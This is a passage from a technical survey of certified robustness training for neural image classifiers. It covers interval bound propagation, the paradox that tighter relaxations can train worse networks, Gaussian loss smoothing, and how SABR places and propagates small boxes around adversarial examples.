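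$$\frac{\|\nabla_\theta W^*_{ij}\|}{W^*_{ij}} \;\le\; c\,\frac{\|\nabla_\theta W^\dagger_{ij}\|}{W^\dagger_{ij}}, \qquad 0\le c<1, \qquad 2Mc(1+c)\le 1-c.$$

Here $M$ is the largest row sum of $W^*$. A value of $c$ up to $1/(1+4M)$ is always small enough.

These conditions come from the current version of the paper. The theorem that Mao and colleagues published at ICLR 2024 required only homogeneous tightness and $c=\tfrac12$, with no limit on the inputs and no condition on $M$. The published proof differentiates the box radius but treats the slope of the loss as fixed, although that slope also depends on the weights. The current proof accounts for changes in both the radius and the logits at the box centre, and it uses the condition on $M$ to do so. Mao and colleagues report that they used a tool described in a 2026 manuscript to formalise all their results in Lean, a language in which a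 computer checks every step of a proof.

The formal check shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the new assumptions are far more restrictive. With $c=\tfrac12$, the last condition requires $M\le\tfrac13$. Since the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the network has no biases, its logits then stay between $-\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac13$. On ten classes, the ordinary loss of such a network can't fall below 1.73, compared with 2.30 for guessing. A network with $M=10$ can produce useful logits, but then $c$ can be at most 0.046. The theorem therefore makes the effect plausible, but only measurements can show that it occurs in trained networks.

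### Measured tightness

Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with radii from $10^{-5}$ to 0.05. With IBP training, tightness rose with the radius until it reached 0.98, so Box was almost exact. With PGD training, tightness barely changed. Müller and colleagues similarly found that replacing Box, the least precise verifier, with DeepPoly or the complete verifier MN-BaB made little difference to the certified accuracy of IBP-trained CIFAR-10 networks, because the networks had already adapted to Box.

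High tightness severely reduced standard accuracy. At radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), this loss also lowered certified accuracy. At radii of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and above, the IBP-trained networks were so much easier to certify that their certified accuracy was higher despite the lower standard accuracy.

How much regularisation a network needs depends on its architecture. Mao and colleagues used IBP at 2/255 to train networks with 3 to 13 layers and measured the share of training images that Box could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks have more capacity and should fit the training set better. Tightness fell until seven layers and then rose. Mao and colleagues conclude that the deepest networks need such strong regularisation to keep their bounds usable that they fit the data worse. The experiment doesn't rule out that deeper networks are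 harder to optimise for other reasons. The result is consistent with the field's preference for CNN7.

Width had a different effect. As Mao and colleagues widened CNN7 from half to 16 times its usual width, tightness gradually fell and certified accuracy on the training set kept rising, though by less each time. In a fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained on MNIST at $\epsilon=0.1$, increasing the width from 100 to 400 neurons lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803 and raised certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9%.

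A further theorem suggests why narrow layers are a problem for intervals. Image datasets often have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, so one linear layer can compress an image to $k$ numbers and a second can restore it without loss. But propagating a box through these two layers enlarges it. For a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a very high-dimensional input space, the restored Box radius is on average $0.64k$ times the original, and even the smallest box around the true outputs grows by a factor of about $0.8\sqrt{k}$. At $k=20$, these factors are 12.7 and 3.5. A hidden layer as wide as the input can copy it, so the box doesn't grow.

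### Whether the cost is inherent

The drop in accuracy from IBP training might be unavoidable. Making a network robust itself lowers accuracy, and perhaps any network that Box can certify has to be inaccurate. If so, a better training method could not recover the lost accuracy.

The second possibility is false in principle, because Box bounds depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. The two-neuron network computes $2x_1$ with a Box radius of $4\epsilon$, but a single neuron with weight 2 computes the same function with the exact radius of $2\epsilon$. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove that for every continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs and every tolerance $\delta>0$, there is a ReLU network whose Box bounds, on every input box, are within $\delta$ of the function's true minimum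 and maximum. So any accurate and robust network has an equally accurate counterpart that Box can certify as well as a complete verifier can certify the original. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find this counterpart, either the network was too small or the optimiser was unsuccessful.

Their proof constructs such a network but doesn't show how to train one. It cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and represents each slice as a sum of local bumps on a grid over the input space. The network clips each slice's output to a fixed range, so at most four slices contribute to the interval error, however many there are. The grid makes the construction unusable for images. Even if each pixel's range is split into only two cells, the grid for 784-pixel MNIST images has $2^{784}$ cells.

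*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh, and shows that no efficient construction can replace the grid. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, it proves that estimating the range of a network with outputs between 0 and 1 is harder than NP-complete problems for any error below ½. An error of ½ is trivial to achieve. If an efficient method could rewrite any network so that Box was nearly exact, a single Box pass would solve this problem, so no such method exists under that assumption, even for a network that is already robust. However, this is a worst-case result about arbitrary networks. Gradient descent doesn't have to rewrite a given network, and it can settle on any function that is easy to certify and still fits the data reasonably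 well.

Other results show limits on what Box can certify at all. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line and give them alternating labels. They prove that no network with one hidden layer, however wide, can classify $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more of these points with Box certifying each one at radius $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$, nine points are too many. The cause is again cancellation. The output has to change direction between points, which requires more and more neurons whose slopes counteract those of earlier ones. These slopes mostly cancel in the output, but Box adds up their sizes, and at one end of the line the total is too large for certification. Networks with two or more hidden layers can avoid this, so the result doesn't apply to CNN7.

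The main theorem by Mirman and colleagues needs only three points on a line, with neighbouring regions that meet when the radius reaches 1. They prove that no ReLU network, whatever its depth and shape, lets Box certify robustness at every radius below 1, although networks with one hidden layer can be robust at all these radii. This is compatible with the theorem by Baader and colleagues, which provides a network that Box can certify for any fixed radius below 1, but a different network for each radius.

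Mirman and colleagues present their limits as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10 between the best certified accuracy at the time, about 60%, and the best standard accuracy, above 95%. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because benchmarks use a fixed $\epsilon$, and as long as the perturbation regions of differently labelled training images don't touch, some network classifies all of these images correctly with Box certificates. Nothing guarantees that this network is of practical size, that gradient descent can find it, or that it is accurate on new images.

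Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether IBP training loses more accuracy than necessary on networks of realistic size. Mao and colleagues compared several methods on the same four-layer network for CIFAR-10. COLT combines adversarial search with bounds more precise than Box, and IBP-R adds a small interval penalty to adversarial training. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

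| Training | $\epsilon$ | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

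Some of the loss in standard accuracy comes from training for robustness itself, since PGD training uses no interval bounds and its standard accuracy still falls by 12 points between the two radii. But at 2/255, most of the standard accuracy lost in IBP training brings no gain in certified accuracy. The IBP-R network, with a tightness of only 0.033, has a standard accuracy 15 points higher than the IBP-trained network and a certified accuracy almost 11 points higher.

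At 8/255, IBP has the highest certified accuracy of the four methods and the lowest standard accuracy. Part of the loss in standard accuracy is avoidable here too, since SABR reached 48.2% standard and 31.2% certified accuracy on the same network, but its tightness was still 0.950. At large radii, every method in this comparison that certified more than 28% of the test images also made Box nearly exact. Better verifiers could change that, because a network with loose bounds may be robust on images that current verifiers can't decide in time.

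## Why tighter bounds did not solve the problem

Researchers tried training with several bounds that were more precise than IBP's over the same perturbation region, but the resulting networks often had lower certified accuracy than IBP-trained ones. If wide intervals cause over-regularisation, more precise bounds should have reduced it. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) call this the paradox of certified training in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*.

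### Five relaxations compared

A convex relaxation uses a simple convex shape to enclose the values that a layer can produce. Jovanović and colleagues compared Box with four relaxations that are more precise and differ mainly in how they treat an unstable ReLU whose input $z$ lies in $[l,u]$. hBox tracks linear layers and stable ReLUs exactly, but gives each unstable ReLU an independent interval $[0,u]$. DeepZ encloses the ReLU curve between two parallel lines with slope $u/(u-l)$. DeepPoly, also called CROWN, has the same upper line, but its lower line is either $0$ or $z$, whichever encloses the smaller area. CROWN-IBP is a hybrid of DeepPoly and Box.

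To measure the precision of each relaxation, they took a normally trained MNIST network, plotted the share of images that the relaxation could certify against the radius, and computed the area under the curve. They then trained small convolutional networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

| Relaxation | Precision score | Certified accuracy, MNIST, 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
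|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The choice of verifier doesn't explain these results. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) certified every network with the complete verifier MN-BaB. Box training still came first on a three-layer network in all four MNIST and CIFAR-10 settings.

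Random variation matters more, because the MNIST result for Box is the best of ten seeds, which averaged 86.1%, while the other relaxations took too much computation to run repeatedly. On a fully connected MNIST network, Box reached 74.0% with its best seed but 70.7% on average, and CROWN-IBP reached 70.5% in its only run. The paradox also depends on the radius. At $\epsilon=0.1$, DeepZ training certified 92.5% of the test images on the fully connected network, compared with 89.5% for Box.

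### Whether the optimiser is to blame

Training with hBox must have done worse than IBP training because of the optimisation. hBox is never less precise than Box, so on the IBP-trained MNIST network it certifies at least the 86.8% of images that Box certifies. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so gradient descent did not find better weights that exist. Jovanović and colleagues prove more generally that if one relaxation is always at least as precise as another, the best certified accuracy that any weights can achieve with it is at least as high.

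This argument doesn't cover DeepPoly, which is more precise than Box on most networks but not on all. Zhang, Chen and colleagues certified IBP-trained networks with both in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). On MNIST at radius 0.3, Box certified 89.3% of the test images and DeepPoly only 34.7%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the two were close, at 41.3% and 39.2%. Weights that are good for Box can therefore have a high DeepPoly loss at large radii, so even a perfect optimiser might not reach them when training with DeepPoly.

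### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues trace the optimisation difficulty to two properties of relaxations, continuity and sensitivity. A relaxation is continuous if small changes in the weights never make its output bounds jump. Its sensitivity is how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights.

Their example of a jump needs only one ReLU, $r=\max(0,x+w)$, with an input $x$ in $[-1,1]$ and an adjustable weight $w$ between −1 and 1. The ReLU's input interval is $[w-1,\,w+1]$, so the lowest possible output is 0, which Box finds exactly. DeepPoly uses the lower line $0$ when $w\le 0$ and the line $z$ when $w>0$, so its lower bound is

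$$l(w)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } -1\le w\le 0\\ w-1 & \text{if } 0<w\le 1.\end{cases}$$

Balauca and colleagues use this function, shifted by a constant, as a toy loss. Starting from $w=0.5$, gradient descent lowers $w$, and the loss falls towards −1. Once a step takes $w$ past zero, the loss jumps to 0. The gradient there is also zero, so gradient descent can't move $w$ back.

The hBox bound can also jump, even though it is never looser than the Box bound. Suppose a network subtracts one copy of $r$ from another, so its output is always 0. While the units are unstable, both relaxations give the lower bound $-(1+w)$. At $w=1$ the units become stably active and hBox represents them exactly, so its bound jumps from −2 to 0, while the Box bound stays at −2. Just below $w=1$, a gradient step to tighten the hBox bound would lower $w$, even though raising $w$ slightly would make the bound exact.

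DeepZ has no jumps, because its two lines merge into the exact ReLU as a unit becomes stable, but it is highly sensitive. To define sensitivity, Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount $\eta$ along the gradient and write each output bound as a ratio of two polynomials in $\eta$. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have. For Box and hBox it is 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear. DeepZ multiplies by the slope $u/(u-l)$, which also depends on the weights. Even in the one-unit example, where this slope is $(1+w)/2$, the lower bound $(w^2-1)/2$ is quadratic.

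The degree grows quickly in larger networks, because adding $M$ fractions with different denominators can multiply it by $M$. For $H$ hidden layers of $M$ neurons, the upper limit for DeepZ and DeepPoly is

$$2\cdot 3^{H-1}M^H,$$

or 60,000 for two layers of 100 neurons. Functions of such high degree can have many poor local optima, though the formula is only a worst case and doesn't count the optima in a real network.

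Jovanović and colleagues found jumps in the bounds of trained MNIST networks, as the theory predicts. They also plotted runs in which gradient descent with DeepPoly or DeepZ ended at a worse bound than with Box. However, they chose the examples that best illustrated the problem from a number of tiny random networks, so the plots don't show how often it happens.

A more controlled experiment deliberately loosened Box in two ways. The first version widened every ReLU's input interval by a fixed amount $\omega$ at each end. The second widened it by a smaller amount that jumped as the bounds changed, so it was tighter than the first but discontinuous. With $\omega=2$ on MNIST, the first version averaged 73.4% certified accuracy. The second averaged 78.3% when jumps were rare and 24.9% when they were 300 times as frequent. Rare jumps therefore did less harm than the extra width, but frequent jumps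 did much more.

Removing a relaxation's flaws one at a time didn't help either, and none of the modified relaxations outperformed Box. For example, always using the line $z$ in DeepPoly removes the jump at $w=0$ but creates another where a unit becomes inactive. Extending the line to inactive units removes that jump too, but makes the bounds extremely loose. Continuity and sensitivity also don't fully predict the ranking, since CROWN-IBP is discontinuous and highly sensitive but did better than the continuous DeepZ on both datasets.

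### CROWN-IBP

DeepPoly needs an input interval for every ReLU before it can choose the lines that bound it. It obtains these intervals by substituting back to the network's input from each layer in turn, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the depth. Zhang and colleagues report that linear relaxations can make training hundreds of times slower.

CROWN-IBP is a compromise between Box and DeepPoly. One forward Box pass computes the intervals for all the ReLUs, and a single backward pass then uses DeepPoly's lines to bound the logit differences $y_i-y_t$ in terms of the input. The computation grows only linearly with depth, and the resulting bounds are sound because the intervals and the lines are both valid.

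The training loss uses a weighted average of this linear bound and the ordinary Box bound:

$$u_i=\beta\,u_i^{\text{linear}}+(1-\beta)\,u_i^{\text{Box}}.$$

Since neither bound can be below the true maximum, their average can't be either. Usually, $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0 while $\epsilon$ grows, so training starts with the linear bound and ends as IBP training. This avoids relying on Box at the beginning, when its bounds are widest. Later work added loss fusion, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as a way to bound the loss directly, without computing every logit difference.

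CROWN-IBP initially performed much better than IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues reported a verified error of 46.03% with CROWN-IBP, compared with 55.88% with IBP. Shi and colleagues then improved the initialisation, which removed most of this advantage. In the published results that Müller and colleagues collected, CROWN-IBP has a certified accuracy of 54.0% at 2/255, compared with 52.9% for IBP. At 8/255, IBP has the higher certified accuracy, with 35.0% compared with 33.4% for CROWN-IBP.

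For the comparison in the table above, Jovanović and colleagues kept $\beta=1$ throughout training, and CROWN-IBP certified 75.4% on MNIST and 24.3% on CIFAR-10. When they moved gradually to Box instead, the same networks reached 86.6% and 30.3%. The linear bound therefore seems to help mainly at the start of IBP training.

Müller and colleagues also tried CROWN-IBP inside SABR, on the small boxes around adversarial examples. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, replacing Box with CROWN-IBP lowered certified accuracy from 61.0% to 56.7%, while standard accuracy stayed almost the same. This may be because a small box leaves less error for a tighter relaxation to remove, while the relaxation still makes the loss harder to optimise. The test covers one setting, and the difference is 43 images.

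### Gaussian loss smoothing

If jumps and poor local optima are the problem, smoothing the loss should make tight relaxations usable. Balauca and colleagues replace the training loss $J(\theta)$ with its average over random changes to the weights:

$$J_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\nu\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\,J(\theta+\nu).$$

Averaging turns each jump into a gradual slope. The smoothed loss is provably infinitely differentiable as long as $J$ doesn't grow too fast, and its local minima are provably shallower. The effect depends on the noise level $\sigma$. On a small network, $\sigma=10^{-6}$ left a poor local minimum of the DeepPoly loss in place, $5\cdot10^{-5}$ removed it, and $5\cdot10^{-4}$ made the loss almost flat.

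No one can compute this average exactly for a real network, so they tested two approximations. The first, PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), adds and subtracts random changes $\nu_i$, compares the two losses, and estimates the gradient from

$$\sum_i \nu_i\big(J(\theta+\nu_i)-J(\theta-\nu_i)\big).$$

PGPE needs no derivatives of the bound, but 256 loss evaluations cover only 128 directions in weight space. The second method, RGS (randomised gradient smoothing), averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but averaging gradients doesn't in general give the gradient of the smoothed loss, because a jump in the loss doesn't appear in the gradient on either side of it.

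PGPE reversed the ranking of Box and DeepPoly on a CIFAR-10 network with about 7,000 parameters. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, ordinary training reached a certified accuracy of 37.7% with Box and 36.7% with DeepPoly, whereas PGPE reached 34.1% and 39.0%. Part of the reversal comes from Box doing worse under PGPE. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, so smoothing wasn't the only change. At 8/255, PGPE with DeepPoly reached 22.2%, still below the 25.7% of ordinary IBP training.

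RGS made it possible to train a five-layer network with 281,000 parameters. The comparison includes MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted sum of the Box loss and the loss at an adversarial example. The percentages are standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% | 41.05% | 29.12% |
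| SABR | 66.73% | 52.11% | 43.30% | 29.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% | 44.53% | 29.62% |
| DeepPoly | 65.43% | 53.16% | – | – |
| DeepPoly with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% | 40.10% | 25.25% |

At 2/255, DeepPoly with RGS had the highest standard and certified accuracy. But DeepPoly without smoothing already certified almost 8 points more than IBP and 1 point more than SABR, so the paradox didn't occur in this setting. Smoothing added less than 2 points. On a wider network with 1.25 million parameters, DeepPoly with RGS certified 59.34%, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP.

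DeepPoly still performed poorly at 8/255, even with smoothing. Balauca and colleagues suspect that certification at large radii requires stronger regularisation than DeepPoly provides. When they started from the IBP-trained network, training with DeepPoly and RGS raised its certified accuracy only from 29.12% to 29.25%. Zhang and colleagues had conjectured the opposite, that linear relaxations regularise too much at large radii, after seeing the weights of one layer shrink on MNIST once $\epsilon$ passed about 0.2. They trained with a relaxation equivalent to DeepZ rather than DeepPoly, so both explanations could be right.

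The main obstacle is computation. At the reported time per epoch, training the five-layer CIFAR-10 network with DeepPoly and RGS would take about 350 GPU-hours, whereas SABR took two hours on one GPU of the same type. Smoothing accounts for only a factor of two, and most of the rest comes from DeepPoly. Balauca and colleagues therefore couldn't train CNN7 this way. With MTL-IBP, CNN7 reaches 63.24% certified accuracy at 2/255, which is higher than the certified accuracy of any network they trained with DeepPoly.

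Their results refute the general claim that tight relaxations train worse networks than Box, at least for small radii and small networks. The practical case for Box still largely holds, because Box takes little enough compute to use with CNN7 and gives better results at large radii. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes IBP as the preferred way to compute bounds during training, and tighter relaxations as the preferred option inside complete verifiers.

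## How SABR chooses and propagates a small box

SABR keeps the Box rules and changes only the input box. For each training image, Müller and colleagues run an attack, place a small box around the point it finds, and minimise the loss that Box computes for it. They kept Box because tighter relaxations make the loss harder to optimise.

### The algorithm

Each training step does the following for every image in the batch.

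1. Clip the perturbation region to valid pixel values. For a pixel with value $x$, the limits are $a=\max(0,x-\epsilon)$ and $b=\min(1,x+\epsilon)$.
2. Set the propagation radius, which is the half-width of the small box, to $\tau=\lambda\,(b-a)/2$. This equals $\lambda\epsilon$ unless clipping has narrowed the pixel's range.
3. Start PGD at a random point between the limits and take eight steps that raise the cross-entropy loss. The result is the adversarial example $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$.
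4. Move $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ inward until the small box fits inside the region. The centre of the box is $c=\min(\max(x_{\mathrm{adv}},\,a+\tau),\,b-\tau)$.
5. Propagate the box $[c-\tau,\,c+\tau]$ with the ordinary Box rules and insert the resulting upper bounds $u_i$ into the robust cross-entropy loss.
6. Average this loss over the batch and take a gradient step on the weights.

The first four PGD steps move each pixel by $0.5\epsilon$, the next three by $0.05\epsilon$ and the last by $0.005\epsilon$. The first four add up to the full width of the region, so any pixel can reach either edge from its random start before the step size drops.

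Step 4 never moves a pixel by more than $\tau$, so the small box always contains the adversarial example. If PGD found the highest loss in the whole region, the Box loss of the small box would be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. PGD isn't guaranteed to find it, so the SABR loss may not be an upper bound. A later proof of robustness doesn't depend on the SABR loss being one.

Summaries of SABR, such as the one in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), give the half-width as $\lambda\epsilon$ for every pixel. In the pseudocode by Müller and colleagues, the half-width is smaller for pixels whose range is clipped. At $\epsilon=8/255$, a black pixel can only take values from 0 to 8/255, so $\lambda=0.7$ gives a half-width of 2.8/255 instead of 5.6/255. The difference matters most on MNIST, where most of each image is black.

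### One pixel

Suppose a pixel has the value 100/255 and $\epsilon=8/255$, so its range is $[92,\,108]/255$. PGD starts it at 95/255, and each step raises it by 4/255 until it reaches 107/255. The next step stops at 108/255, the upper edge of the region. With $\lambda=0.7$, the small box has a half-width of 5.6/255, so centring it at 108/255 would extend it to 113.6/255, outside the region. SABR therefore moves the centre down to 102.4/255, which makes the small box $[96.8,\,108]/255$.

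For $\epsilon=2/255$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the same pixel has the range $[98,\,102]/255$ and the small box has a half-width of 0.2/255. The centre moves from 102/255 to 101.8/255, which gives the box $[101.6,\,102]/255$.

The box for $\epsilon=8/255$ contains the pixel's original value, but the box for $\epsilon=2/255$ doesn't. In general, the centre can be at most $(1-\lambda)\epsilon$ from the original value of an unclipped pixel, so the box always contains that value when $\lambda$ is at least 0.5. At $\lambda=0.7$, training covers the original image as well as the adversarial example, unless some pixels are clipped.

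### From IBP training to adversarial training

At $\lambda=1$, the small box is as wide as the region, so it fits in only one position and covers the whole region. The attack then has no effect, and SABR is identical to IBP training. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the box shrinks to the adversarial example and the width of every interval in the network shrinks to zero. The loss then approaches the ordinary cross-entropy at that point, which is the loss used in adversarial training.

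The two-neuron network from the first section shows what happens between these extremes. Let both inputs range from −1 to 1, and let the wrong logit minus the correct one be $h_1+h_2-3$, which equals $2x_1-3$. Its true maximum is −1, so the network is robust. Box over the whole region gives a radius of 4 and an upper bound of $-3+4=1$, for a loss of 1.31. In SABR, PGD moves $x_1$ to 1 and the centre of the small box is at $x_1=1-\lambda$. The logit difference there is $-1-2\lambda$ and the Box radius is $4\lambda$, so the upper bound is

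$$u=-1-2\lambda+4\lambda=-1+2\lambda.$$

At $\lambda=0.1$, the bound is −0.8 and the loss is 0.37, close to the true worst-case loss of 0.31. The error in the bound has fallen from 2 to 0.2.

In $d$ dimensions, the small box takes up a fraction $\lambda^d$ of the region's volume, which is almost none of it for images. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so the fraction is $10^{-3072}$ at $\lambda=0.1$ and about $10^{-476}$ at $\lambda=0.7$. Earlier methods also propagated subsets of the allowed changes, for adversarial patches and for geometric changes such as rotations. In those settings, the number of subsets needed to cover all the allowed changes is constant or grows linearly with the number of pixels. Müller and colleagues point out that it grows exponentially for the $\ell_\infty$ regions SABR uses. SABR trains on a single box per image at each step, so the box's position matters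 a great deal.

### The location of the box

Müller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=2/255$. They trained networks with $\lambda=0.05$, changed only the rule for placing the box, and certified the first 1,000 test images.

| Location of the small box | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Around the PGD point, moved inward (SABR) | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Around the PGD point, may stick out of the region | 80.0% | 61.9% |
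| Around the result of a one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| At a random place in the region | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| Around the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |

With $\lambda=0.05$, a box centred on the original image covers changes of up to 0.1/255 per pixel. Training on it is the same as IBP training with one-twentieth of the test radius. The network learns to classify well, but the loss does not penalise errors outside the box.

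Placing the box at random raises certified accuracy by less than one point, even though the box reaches further out. The effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out. Suppose the loss were linear in the pixels and its 3,072 slopes came from a normal distribution with mean zero. Moving every pixel to its worse edge would then raise the loss about 77 times as much as a typical random point in the region changes it. A randomly placed box is therefore almost as easy for the network as one around the original image. Random placement also gave the highest standard accuracy, perhaps because it trains the network on slightly noisy copies of each image, a common way to improve accuracy.

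The one-step attack, FGSM (fast gradient sign method), computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves each pixel by $\epsilon-\tau$ in the direction that raises the loss. SABR's certified accuracy is 34 points higher than the centred box's, and placing the box with FGSM achieves 31 of those points. The box therefore needs to lie in a direction that raises the loss, but finding the worst point matters much less.

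Letting the box stick out raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points, or nine images, which is too few to show a real benefit. The increase makes sense, because such a box trains the network for slightly larger changes than the test allows. At $\lambda=0.05$, the box can extend at most 0.1/255 beyond the region. At $\lambda=0.7$ and $\epsilon=8/255$, a box around a point at the edge would extend 5.6/255 beyond it, so moving the box inward could matter far more there than in this experiment.

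The location of the box should matter less at large $\lambda$, because the centre has less room to move. It can move by $0.95\epsilon$ in either direction when $\lambda=0.05$, but only by $0.3\epsilon$ when $\lambda=0.7$, and not at all when $\lambda=1$. The ablation therefore shows that the attack is important for small boxes, but it does not show how much the attack adds at 8/255.

The location of the boxes matters during training because it determines which errors gradient descent corrects. In the loss measurements described earlier, moving the boxes from original images to adversarial examples changed the loss only modestly, because training had already made those networks robust and lowered their loss at adversarial examples.

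### Choosing λ and the other settings

Müller and colleagues keep $\lambda$ constant during training but use a different value for each benchmark. The times are for one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | $\lambda$ | Half-width of the small box | Weight of the $\ell_1$ penalty | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | $10^{-5}$ | 3 h 23 min |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | $10^{-6}$ | 3 h 20 min |
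| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.2/255 | $10^{-6}$ | 7 h 6 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.7 | 5.6/255 | 0 | 7 h 20 min |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.4/255 | $10^{-6}$ | 57 h 24 min |

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger radius has the larger $\lambda$. The difference is larger on CIFAR-10, where raising $\epsilon$ from 2/255 to 8/255 makes it four times as large but makes the small box 28 times as wide. At 8/255, the box has a half-width of 5.6/255, almost three times the radius in the 2/255 setting. SABR at 8/255 is much closer to IBP training than its name suggests, which fits the earlier finding that the SABR-trained network at this radius had a tightness of 0.950.

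Müller and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with values of $\lambda$ from 0.0125 to 1. As $\lambda$ decreased, standard accuracy and accuracy under a PGD attack both increased. Certified accuracy, measured with the complete verifier MN-BaB, rose at first because the networks became more accurate, then fell because the intervals no longer constrained the networks enough for the verifier to succeed. The best $\lambda$ for certified accuracy therefore lies between the two extremes and has to be tuned by trial for each dataset and radius.

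Training begins with one epoch (a pass over the training data) on unaltered images. The radius $\epsilon$ then grows from zero to its final value over 80 epochs on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and over 20 epochs on MNIST. Since $\lambda$ is constant, the small box grows in the same proportion. The network then trains at the full radius until epoch 70 on MNIST, 160 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 180 on TinyImageNet and at the other CIFAR-10 radius. The learning rate drops by a factor of five twice, both times after $\epsilon$ has stopped growing. SABR initialises the weights with the scheme by Shi and colleagues. It also uses their two penalty terms while $\epsilon$ grows, but computes them from the intervals of the small box.

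Batch normalisation uses a mean and a variance for each unit. When SABR propagates the small box, it computes both from the unaltered images in the current batch. With these values fixed, the normalisation is a linear layer, and the usual Box rule applies. During the PGD attack, the layers instead use running averages from earlier batches, as they do after training. The attack therefore targets a slightly different network from the one that receives the box.

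The $\ell_1$ penalty multiplies the sum of the absolute values of the weights by the small factor in the table and adds the result to the loss. Such penalties are common in ordinary training, but this one also narrows the intervals directly because it lowers the row norms of the linear layers.

The attack takes up much of the training time because each of its eight PGD steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, certification still took longer than training, at around 28 hours with MN-BaB on a somewhat faster GPU.

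The Box bounds on the small box remain sound under all of these settings. With $\lambda<1$, the bounds hold for every input in the small box but don't cover the rest of the region. While $\epsilon$ is growing, they hold for a smaller box. The $\ell_1$ penalty is a separate term and doesn't change them. With batch normalisation, the bounds hold for the network that uses the current batch's mean and variance, which is slightly different from the network a verifier later receives, which uses the stored averages.

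### Shrinking unstable ReLU outputs

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues made one further change, and this one does make the bounds unsound. When a ReLU is unstable over the small box, with an input interval $[l,u]$, the Box rule gives the output interval $[0,u]$. They replace it with

$$[0,\;0.8\,u].$$

A unit with the input interval $[-1,3]$ thus gets the output interval $[0,2.4]$, although it can output any value up to 3. Stable units keep their usual intervals, and the network still computes the ordinary ReLU.

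Shrinking further reduces the growth of the box. If the input radius of an unstable unit increases slightly, its output radius increases by 0.4 times that amount instead of 0.5 times. But because the intervals exclude some values that the network can produce, the computed loss is no longer an upper bound on the loss, even within the small box. It can fall below the loss at the adversarial example, which cannot happen in ordinary SABR as long as the attack and the box use the same batch-normalisation values.

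The change also introduces the kind of discontinuity that Jovanović and colleagues blame for optimisation problems. When $l$ rises past zero, the unit becomes stable and the top of its output interval jumps from $0.8u$ to $u$. This probably does little harm, since SABR-trained networks have few unstable units. For the same reason, shrinking can't narrow the intervals by much in total unless those few units are especially important.

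Müller and colleagues used shrinking only for the network in their main CIFAR-10 results at 2/255. They trained their ablation networks without it, so it is unknown how much shrinking alone contributed to the published accuracy.

### Small boxes in other training problems

Any training loss based on interval bounds can use a small box instead of the full region. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* does this for distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. Its loss, SABR-Dist, bounds the student's features over a small box around an adversarial example. As the box grows from a very small size, the loss goes from depending mainly on the features at the adversarial example to depending mainly on the interval bounds. Other researchers have changed the shape of the region, the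 way the attack finds a location, or the kind of network.

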